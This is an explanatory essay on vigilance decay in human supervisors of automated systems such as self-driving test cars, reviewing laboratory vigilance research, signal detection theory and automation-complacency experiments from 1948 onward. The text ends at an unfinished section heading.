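# Why human supervisors lose vigilance as an automated system on trial improves

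## What a supervised stage asks of the person watching

A supervised stage is a trial period in which an automated system does a job while a human supervisor watches and can step in. Researchers have known for decades that supervisors tend to stop watching closely as the system improves, because they have less to do.

Self-driving test cars are the plainest example. Experimental software drives the car along ordinary streets while a paid safety driver sits behind the wheel without steering. At Uber's self-driving division in early 2018, safety drivers had to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, a posture the company chose to keep them vigilant and quick to take over. They had to watch the road and the software's behaviour, log unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, and take control in an emergency. These details come from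 *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash in which one of these cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

### Two jobs

The safety driver is there to prevent harm while nobody yet knows how safe the software is. The trial also has to produce evidence on whether the car can do without a safety driver. California's current rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in April 2026, reflect both purposes. They require a test driver to supervise the car and be able to take over immediately. They also define testing as operation on public roads for the purpose of "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the system can do.

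To gather evidence, a company in California must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it may apply to test an ordinary car without one. For trucks of 10,001 pounds or more, it needs 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which may come from other states. The company must then cover the same distance again with nobody at the wheel before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

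Developers also value supervised miles on public roads. By 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Waymo also tests in simulation and on closed courses, but according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), driving on public roads provides some of the most direct measures of how the system performs.

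Preventing harm and gathering evidence both depend on the supervisor paying attention. The NTSB found that Uber's safety strategy assumed an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take over in time. The need for attention is less obvious in gathering evidence. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist while the safety driver is looking elsewhere, and the cyclist swerves out of the way. Nobody intervenes or files a collision report. The car's logs may have recorded the episode, but someone would have to search for it.

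Companies applying to test vehicles without a driver in California must report miles, system failures, collisions and braking events. Some of these do not depend on what the supervising driver noticed, but none measures how closely the driver was watching.

### Who has to watch the road

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), following SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The main difference between levels here is who has to watch the road, and when.

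At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the person must watch the road the whole time and correct the car when necessary. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over when the system issues a request. At Levels 4 and 5 the person is a passenger. A Level 4 car can drive itself only under set conditions, such as within one part of a city, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a competent human driver could.

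Test cars fit this scheme awkwardly. A Level 4 car is designed to drive without anyone watching it, but someone must watch it during the trial. SAE International still classifies the car as Level 4, and calls the Level 2 label incorrect, because the level describes the design and not the stage of testing. That is reasonable for engineers, but the person in the seat has much the same duty as a Level 2 driver, which is to watch the road all the time.

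The safety driver's duty is also harder than that of a Level 3 user. A Level 3 system is supposed to warn its user in time to respond, but a safety driver can't count on a warning and has to catch failures the software has not detected. In the plain-language chart that PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces for the public, a person with an automated driving feature switched on is not driving, even in the driver's seat. The safety driver is unusual in having to keep watching the road while not driving by that definition.

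### Failures, misses and interventions

Describing how well supervision works requires three terms. The *failure rate* is how often the system does something that needs correcting, per mile, per hour or per action. The *miss rate* is the share of those failures that the supervisor does not correct in time. An *intervention* is any time the supervisor takes over from the system, stops it or corrects it.

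Interventions are the easiest of these to count, but they are a poor stand-in for failures. A nervous driver may grab the wheel when the car would have coped, and a driver who misses a failure won't intervene. So if interventions become rarer over a trial, it could be because the car has improved, because its drivers trust it more, or because they are watching less.

### Three time scales

Attention can fall within a single shift, over weeks of use, or over a whole trial as the system improves. Here, "vigilance decay" refers to all three.

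Of the declines in vigilance, psychologists have studied the one within a shift longest. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the laboratory work back to Norman Mackworth, who found in 1948 that people watching for rare signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the drop came within five minutes in some later experiments. Uber required its safety drivers to take a break only after four and a half hours of driving, though it recommended one after two and a half. A city street offers more to look at than a laboratory display, so the half-hour figure does not apply directly to a car, but the gap is still large. Rest does help within a shift. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed the decline.

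Over weeks, a safety driver who covers the same route every day gets to know the car and where it struggles. If the driver glances at a phone at a long red light and nothing goes wrong, the glance can become a habit. A night's sleep will not undo the habit, because it comes from learning rather than tiredness. This can happen even if the car has not changed. Laboratory sessions of an hour or two are too short to show it well, so the evidence has to come from people who live or work with a system for longer.

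Over a trial, engineers fix faults and the system fails less often. The NTSB, citing research that goes back to 1982, concluded that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails: "the better the automation system, the more likely the operator is to become complacent." Hiring new drivers does not solve this problem, because someone who joins in the second year meets a car that rarely fails and never sees the early failures that made the first drivers wary. California's rules reflect the problem in a small way by requiring that a company's training for test drivers match their experience to the system's technical maturity.

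The three scales overlap. The same person can be in the fourth hour of a shift, the third month on a route and the second year of a test programme.

### Decrement, complacency, sleepiness and distraction

A supervisor may miss a failure for quite different reasons, which are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ.

People who watch continuously for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as minutes or hours pass, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. The standard example is the wartime radar operator who, even when well rested and trying hard, misses more echoes as the watch goes on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the effect among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause remains in dispute.

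*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little to catch its failures, typically because it has rarely failed. It depends on a person's experience with the system, not on time spent watching, so it can be present from the first minute of a shift. A safety driver may be awake and watching the road but no longer cover the brake at a junction that the car has handled well two hundred times. The NTSB's evidence for complacency includes the grounding of a passenger ship, aviation crashes and studies of air traffic control. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, cites work that makes the same distinction between failure to observe changes (the decrement) and too much trust in computers (complacency).

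Sleepiness is simpler because it follows from lost sleep and the hour of the day, however well or badly the system performs. One SAE International example of a person failing at the Level 3 role is a user who has dozed off and can't respond to a request to take over. Rest is an obvious remedy. In a February 2018 memo, Uber reminded the supervisors of its safety drivers that drivers who felt fatigued should, if necessary, go home and rest without fear of discipline.

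With *deliberate distraction*, the supervisor chooses to do something else. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video from inside its cars and found 18 safety drivers who had broken its ban on using mobile phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Phone use is one kind of *competing task*, meaning any other activity that draws on the supervisor's attention. Employers also assign competing tasks. Uber's safety drivers occasionally had to look away from the road to log events on a tablet. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents, reported between 1986 and 1992, in which distraction by another task was the most common reason crews failed to monitor their systems. Her example is the airliner that crashed near Miami in December 1972.

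In real cases, these causes combine. After hours of uneventful watching, a phone is tempting, and the car's good record makes it feel safe to pick one up. Lost sleep seems to worsen the vigilance decrement itself, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. There is also some evidence that complacency and boredom go together. In a study of 40 students that Gawron reports, those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring an automated system for failures, and they also tended to score high on proneness to boredom (a correlation of about 0.6). This is weak evidence on its own, because the study was small and included only students.

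The causes of a lapse are also hard to separate afterwards. A person may stop responding for a while because they fell asleep, looked away or started to daydream, and Klein and Feltmate point out that the gap looks much the same in the data in each case. In the Tempe case, the NTSB ruled out fatigue but described the safety driver's long glances away from the road both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because complacency might explain why she felt able to look away deliberately.

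### How a good record weakens the check

Early in a trial, the car fails often, and each intervention gives the safety driver practice and a reminder that the car makes mistakes. As engineers fix the faults, the driver intervenes much less often and gets little of either, but watching takes as much effort as before.

The driver who relaxes at this point has a reason to. A thousand uneventful miles are evidence that the next mile will be uneventful too, and almost every time the driver looks away, nothing happens. But an attentive person was supervising the car during those miles. If that person now watches less, the record no longer reflects how the car is being supervised. The record still seems to improve, because failures that nobody notices aren't counted against the car.

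A driver's loss of vigilance can cancel out the safety gained from a better car. Suppose a car fails ten times in 1,000 miles and its driver catches nine of the failures, so one gets through. A year later the car fails only twice in 1,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to it and catches just one, so one still gets through. The car fails a fifth as often, and the drop in interventions from nine to one looks like progress, but people crossing the street are in as much danger as before.

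If the driver's miss rate had only doubled, from one failure in ten to two in ten, the better car would have made the street much safer despite the driver's lost attention. The street gets safer only if the car's failure rate falls faster than the driver's miss rate rises. Checking this requires measuring the miss rate, and a count of interventions leaves out the failures the driver missed.

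## The vigilance decrement: from radar watches in 1948 to present theories

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips of German submarines, and they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on crew workload. Mackworth devised a laboratory task that was about as monotonous as watching radar but much easier to score.

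### The clock test

A person watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements.

People on a two-hour watch caught about 85% of the skips in the first half hour and about 75% in the second, so their miss rate rose from about 15% to about 25% on a task that required nothing but looking. Detection fell only a little further after that. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

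The half-hour break restored performance completely. Another group had to listen for a telephone call while they watched, which made them worse overall. When the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Mackworth told a third group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference.

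Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's aims does not prevent the decline. The phone call fits that conclusion only if the interruption helped, not the encouragement, and we can't tell from the experiment which it was. Noyes notes in a history of the field that Mackworth had more success with feedback and, in the short term, with amphetamines.

### Seeing worse or reporting less

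A watcher can miss a skip because it no longer stands out, or because they half-noticed it and decided it was nothing. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance, which let them separate these two possibilities by counting false alarms as well as misses. A *hit* is a report of a signal that was there, a *miss* is a failure to report one, and a *false alarm* is a report of a signal that was not there.

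The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence. Signals give more than non-signals on average, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, so it measures how well the person can tell signals from non-signals. The *response criterion*, c, is how much evidence the person demands before reporting anything. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

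d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose a watcher starts with 84% hits and 2% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. An hour later the hit rate is 75%. If only the criterion has become stricter, false alarms will also have fallen, to about 0.9%. If only sensitivity has dropped, to about 2.4, false alarms will have risen to about 4%. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone which change took place.

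A safety driver with a stricter criterion would see the car drift towards the kerb as clearly as ever, but would wait longer before deciding that something was wrong. A clearer view of the road would therefore help little.

A stricter criterion can also be quite rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion, expressed as a ratio β. It states how much likelier the evidence must be under "signal" than under "no signal" before a report is worthwhile:

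β = [P(no signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If signals go from one event in 100 to one in 1,000, the first bracket grows about tenfold, and an ideal watcher should require evidence about ten times as strong. The criterion drops again when a miss would do great harm, which is why a safety driver should still brake on a suspicion. But a driver who has learned that suspicions are nearly always wrong will be slower to brake.

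People seem to make this kind of adjustment during a watch. Training usually packs many signals into a short time, so newcomers start a watch expecting too many and then lower their expectations. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Angus Craig's analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which watchers judge how common signals are partly by how often they report one. Each miss would then make signals seem rarer and the watcher more reluctant to report the next one.

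### When sensitivity itself falls

Two of the first studies to apply the theory, both published in 1963, had conflicting results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman showed that the result could depend on the task.

His listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In one task they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound. In the other, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that listeners became stricter about what they reported as a target. Sensitivity fell only when they had to compare tones from memory at 30 a minute.

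Later work suggested that this rule was too narrow. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. But in 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of that loss might not be real. Watchers in most vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms, so when their criterion gets stricter, hits fall but false alarms hardly can. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity even if the watchers' actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

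To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they added tempting wrong answers, such as words for creatures without four legs. When they analysed only the targets and the tempting words, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity held steady.

More recent experiments add a third possibility, the *lapse*, in which the person briefly takes in nothing. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals shown to 99 adults, because someone who misses even an obvious signal has probably lapsed. They found evidence of a stricter criterion, weaker sensitivity and more lapses. But *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, and none in sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not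 declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the decline to the criterion.

The evidence increasingly suggests that criterion shifts and lapses are the usual causes of the decrement. Klein and Feltmate still think a loss of sensitivity can't be ruled out for every task. Such a loss is still most likely to be found in Parasuraman's tasks, which require fast comparisons from memory.

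### When signals are very rare

The clock test had dozens of signals an hour, whereas a safety driver in a good test car may go for days without one. In 1970, Michel Loeb and John Binford ran an auditory monitoring experiment with only one signal per session. This design is closer to real supervision, but each listener supplies a single hit or miss per session, so estimating a detection rate takes many sessions.

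Research on visual search offers an easier way to study rarity. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. When tools were rare, people also got into the habit of giving up too soon on pictures that seemed to contain none.

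Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff soon suggested a less worrying explanation. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), they let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Their volunteers had apparently seen the rare targets but pressed "no" out of habit. When Wolfe and colleagues offered the same option with simulated X-rays of luggage, the misses persisted. They attributed these misses mainly to a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

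Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and showed the same set to radiologists in a separate session where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the separate session.

The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement are easily confused because both typically involve rare targets. But detection can decline during a session even when targets are fairly common. In the 2025 conference study *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people monitored a stream of images in which 10%, 15% or 20% were targets, and their detection fell over time. The low-prevalence effect depends on how rarely targets appear, so it can affect even a rested supervisor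 at the start of a shift. This effect bears most directly on a trial in which the system keeps improving, because the system's errors become rarer.

### Why attention declines

Signal detection theory describes what changes during a watch without explaining why. Psychologists have offered four main kinds of explanation, which make different predictions about rest, workload and motivation.

| Explanation | Rest | Workload | Motivation |
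|---|---|---|---|
| Under-arousal and boredom | Helps by breaking the monotony, as a change of task should | Watching is too easy, so more activity should help | Helps if it rouses the watcher |
| Depletion of effortful attention | The best remedy, and better than switching to another demanding task | Watching is hard, and harder tasks should bring a steeper decline | Can raise performance overall but should not stop the decline |
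| Mind-wandering and loss of control | Can help, but is not essential | Demanding tasks suffer more when attention drifts | Can slow or stop the decline |
| Poor task design | Treats a symptom | Depends on the display and on how much control the watcher has | Should matter less than redesigning the task |

The oldest of these explanations is boredom. People doing badly on a watch tend to show lower physiological arousal, and Gawron lists caffeine, nicotine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock among the things that reduce the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that jumping spiders have a vigilance decrement much like the human one, and caffeine reduces theirs too. But low arousal can't fully explain the decline, because newly trained operators decline more than experienced ones even though they seem more aroused and more motivated.

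Watching also feels demanding, whereas the boredom theory suggests it should feel easy. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students spend 50 minutes inspecting pictures of electronic parts, one in twenty of which was damaged. Half of them pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and held back for damaged ones, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly. If mindlessness caused the decline, the second group should have found the work less taxing. But both groups rated it almost equally demanding, near the upper end of the scale and far above a simple card-sorting task, and both reported more distress than the card sorters.

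Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued more broadly in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that continuous watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can replenish it. Blood flow to the brain also declines along with performance during a watch. High workload ratings show that watching takes effort, but not that the supply has run out, since forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also hard work.

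Rest provides a more direct test. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, gave 266 students a demanding visual task. For a little under two minutes in the middle, some rested, some switched to watching for letters and some carried on. Sensitivity rose slightly after rest and fell in the other two groups. A second experiment, with 521 students and two further kinds of interruption, again found rest best and carrying on worst.

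Depletion theory predicts this result. But Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, and later simulations described by Klein and Feltmate show that A′ can drop when only the criterion has moved. Sharpe and Tyndall also object, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, that depletion does not fully explain why performance can fall so quickly and then recover after such a short break.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that the supply of attention stays constant but control over where it goes weakens. The mind is always inclined to turn to its own concerns, so as control weakens, more attention goes to daydreams and less to the task. Opportunity-cost theories are similar, but explain this shift as a choice. The longer nothing happens, the more worthwhile it seems to think about something else.

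Recent studies give this view some support. In research that Lupiáñez and colleagues summarize, greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the increase over time in mind-wandering and media multitasking. Media multitasking in the laboratory is similar to a safety driver using a phone.

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the idea with feedback. Students watched characters appear about once a second and pressed a key for each zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, but only some saw their accuracy during the pause. If performance declined because attention ran out, feedback might raise performance overall but should not stop the decline, since it gave nobody extra rest.

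Among 595 students doing a nine-minute task, sensitivity fell by 0.6 standard deviations from the first block to the last without feedback and hardly at all with it. In a second experiment, lasting 18 minutes, feedback reduced the fall from about 1.1 standard deviations to 0.4. A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, showed no benefit. Robison and colleagues suspect that these students, who scored higher on reasoning tests, already kept track of their own performance. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. Depletion alone can't easily explain the results of the first two experiments, but it could still be one cause.

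Peter Hancock argues in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that the decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by treatment. In his view, designers cause it by making people stare at displays that show almost nothing, and psychologists then study it as if it were a natural limit of the mind.

Some older experiments fit his argument. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view until someone notices them. Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline. But their watchers still missed many signals, and in an experiment by Harry Jerison, detection declined almost immediately when people watched three displays at once. Design evidently matters a great deal, but giving people more to look at does not reliably prevent the decline.

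Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, are less hopeful about how much design can prolong attention. They cite declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work, and suspect a biological limit that motivation can raise only modestly. They acknowledge that the evidence does not establish such a limit and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate. Like Hancock, they think designers should stop giving people long, passive watches.

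No single theory explains all of these results. Nearly all of the theories imply that rest helps, and all of them imply that a reminder to pay attention has little effect.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to create this kind of job. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate and to check that the automatic system is working. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

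She was sceptical of the obvious remedies. An alarm can alert the operator to a fault, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also worried about what happens after the operator notices a problem. Operators who seldom control the process themselves lose skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

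## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation, 1981 to 2010

When Bainbridge wrote in 1983, psychologists had hardly begun to study how people monitor automated systems, so she had to base her argument on Mackworth's vigilance research.

In 1976 the coding manual for NASA's collection of incident reports defined *complacency* as self-satisfaction that may lead to a loss of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Earl Wiener of the University of Miami had surveyed cockpit automation with NASA's Renwick Curry in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). In a 1981 talk, he asked whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety. According to Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), Wiener described complacency as a state with "a low index of suspicion". He proposed that researchers study it to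 develop countermeasures.

### Two early null results

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, at the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical research institute, had by then begun looking for complacency in the laboratory. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists* (1982), they had 16 experienced controllers watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and press a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went out of range. Half of them then corrected the altitude themselves. The others expected the computer to correct it and had to step in only if the computer failed, but it never failed.

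The second group took slightly longer to notice the deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one person in each group missed a single deviation. The experiment was a weak test of complacency because the computer took over only the correction, and both groups had to find every deviation themselves.

In their next experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) also automated the detection. They asked 40 students to look for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. For half of the students, a computer pointed out these pairs but missed two in the two-hour session, one about 15 minutes in and one near the end. Each group of 20 students therefore had 40 chances to catch the missed pairs. The students with the computer's help caught 35, and those without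 it caught 36.

The aided students took 28 seconds on average to find the first pair, and the unaided students took 14. For the second pair, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds. The gap closed mainly because the unaided students became ten seconds slower. The aided students gained only about two seconds, although Prinzel describes them as slow on the first failure and faster on the second, which might suggest that the first failure had put them on guard.

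All the misses in both groups came at the second pair, so the miss rates being compared are five students out of 20 and four out of 20. Even if the computer's help had doubled the miss rate from 20% to 40%, an experiment of this size would probably not have shown it. Thackray and Touchstone themselves thought a firm answer might need long field studies in which researchers introduced rare failures under realistic conditions.

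### The 1993 flight-simulator experiments

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) suspected that the students had done well because they had only one job. Pilots who report complacency usually have several. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, the researchers therefore gave people three tasks at once on a simple computer flight simulator, in four 30-minute sessions. Forty people took part across two experiments.

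Two of the tasks were manual. People used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level. The third task was to monitor four temperature and pressure gauges, which a computer normally did for them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on the research, describes this monitoring task in a version with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle. The computer usually detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

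The researchers varied how many of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period the computer caught. In the high-reliability condition it caught 14 (87.5%), leaving two for the person to find, and in the low-reliability condition it caught nine (56.25%), leaving seven. Reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause more trouble. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, in which people form an early impression of something and then stop questioning it.

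People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see a displaced pointer, but the competing tasks had drawn their attention elsewhere. This differs from the problem Mackworth studied, because his watchers had nothing else to do.

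In the 1992 version, the researchers also shut the automation down for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant automation then began to catch more malfunctions, but they still caught fewer than the others did.

The instructions may partly explain why this result differed from the earlier null result. Thackray and Touchstone had told their students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. Parasuraman and colleagues told people to focus on the two manual tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervising. People who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions.

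### High reliability and constant reliability

In the 1993 experiment, people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The number they caught did not differ significantly between the high constant level, which was fairly good, and the low one, which was quite poor, so the result does not show that people watch a better system less closely.

If people using constant automation missed two-thirds of its failures at either level of reliability, about 4.7 malfunctions got through every ten minutes with the poorer automation and about 1.3 with the better. Improving the automation made the system safer because the miss rate stayed the same. The varying automation left people an average of 4.5 malfunctions to find, and at 82% detection about 0.8 got through. So fewer malfunctions went uncorrected with the varying automation than with the better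 constant automation, even though the varying automation was less reliable on average.

Other experiments provide evidence that higher reliability itself weakens monitoring. May and colleagues, also in 1993, varied reliability on similar tasks and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people who monitored without automation. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson also linked high reliability to poorer monitoring.

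People may also be slower to realise that a good system is getting worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 analysis of data from 60 people, looked at an automated aid whose reliability sometimes fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. People reported small losses less often when the aid had started at 90% reliability than when it had started at 75%. Statistically, the loss should have been easier to spot in the better aid, because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by a fifth.

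### One failure at a time

Even the better automation in the 1993 experiments failed 12 times an hour, far too often for a trial on public roads or for airline use. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996, when they gave 36 students only one failure in each 30-minute session. Students were worse at catching it when they also had the manual flight tasks than when they only monitored the gauges, and they caught it less often in the last ten minutes of a session than in the first ten. These results suggest that competing tasks and time on watch can both weaken monitoring within a single half-hour session.

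Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested whether people could catch a single failure across three sessions. Participants performed a manual flying task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays took more mental effort to check.

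This laboratory study is the most relevant to a long trial because it covers both a more reliable system and a more experienced supervisor. People got worse at monitoring with practice, even though practice improves performance at most jobs. The experiment lasted only three sessions, however, so it doesn't show whether the decline would level off after a month.

As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring got worse. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on two closely matching experiments, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored less well. This doesn't show that trust caused the poor monitoring. A long run without failures gives people a reason to trust the system and to look elsewhere, and they could look elsewhere without feeling much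 trust.

### Pilots, controllers and where they looked

Experiments on students with a few minutes' joystick practice may overstate how often professionals neglect a gauge. In Thackray and Touchstone's 1982 experiment, the controllers found deviations faster and missed fewer than students who had done the same task earlier, but they slowed down in the last half hour just as the students had.

Later research found complacency in trained pilots and air traffic controllers as well. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman reported that private pilots noticed fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system alerted them to problems than when they had to check for themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload as long as it was accurate. When it failed to predict a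 conflict, controllers were less likely to notice that conflict than when they had no aid.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements, and the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. A count of glances is more direct evidence than a missed signal because it shows where the controllers were looking.

People can monitor automation poorly even when its display is in plain view. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still monitored them poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. In the same year, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking task, so that anyone looking at the moving target was also looking at the gauges, but people still missed the automation's failures. A record of someone's gaze can therefore show that they weren't watching the gauges, but looking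 at the gauges doesn't prove that they were monitoring them.

### The first failure

Averages over many failures can also hide the *first-failure effect*, in which people respond especially badly to the first failure after a long run of perfect operation and then do better on later ones. Not every experiment has found this effect. The comparison with the unaided students shows that Thackray and Touchstone's times are a poor example of it, though they are sometimes cited as one.

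Research on trust gives a reason to expect the effect. According to Prinzel, people's trust in a machine often falls after a malfunction and then recovers if no more follow. A failure would then make a supervisor more alert only for a while, and as failures became rarer, the supervisor would spend less time in that more alert state. If the effect is real, an experiment with 24 failures in two hours will make supervision look better than it would be in a trial where the first serious failure kills someone.

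### Small groups and frequent failures

Most of these experiments were small. The 1982 study had eight controllers in each condition. The 1992 version of the flight-simulator experiment divided 24 people among four patterns of reliability. It found no difference between high and low constant reliability, but with about six people at each level, it could easily have missed a moderate one. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training, but divided them between two lengths of training and three kinds of reliability.

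Miss rates are harder to measure when failures are realistically rare. An experimenter who inserts a dozen failures an hour can estimate each person's miss rate within an afternoon. With only one failure per person, the experimenter would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%. That is several times as many as took part in any of these studies.

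The large effects are more trustworthy. The gap between 82% and 33% is too wide to dismiss as chance, and Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the comparison in 1997. It remains uncertain how quickly the miss rate rises as failures become very rare, among professional supervisors who could hurt someone by missing one. None of these experiments measured that increase, which determines whether improving a system on trial makes it safer.

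### How often should a supervisor look?

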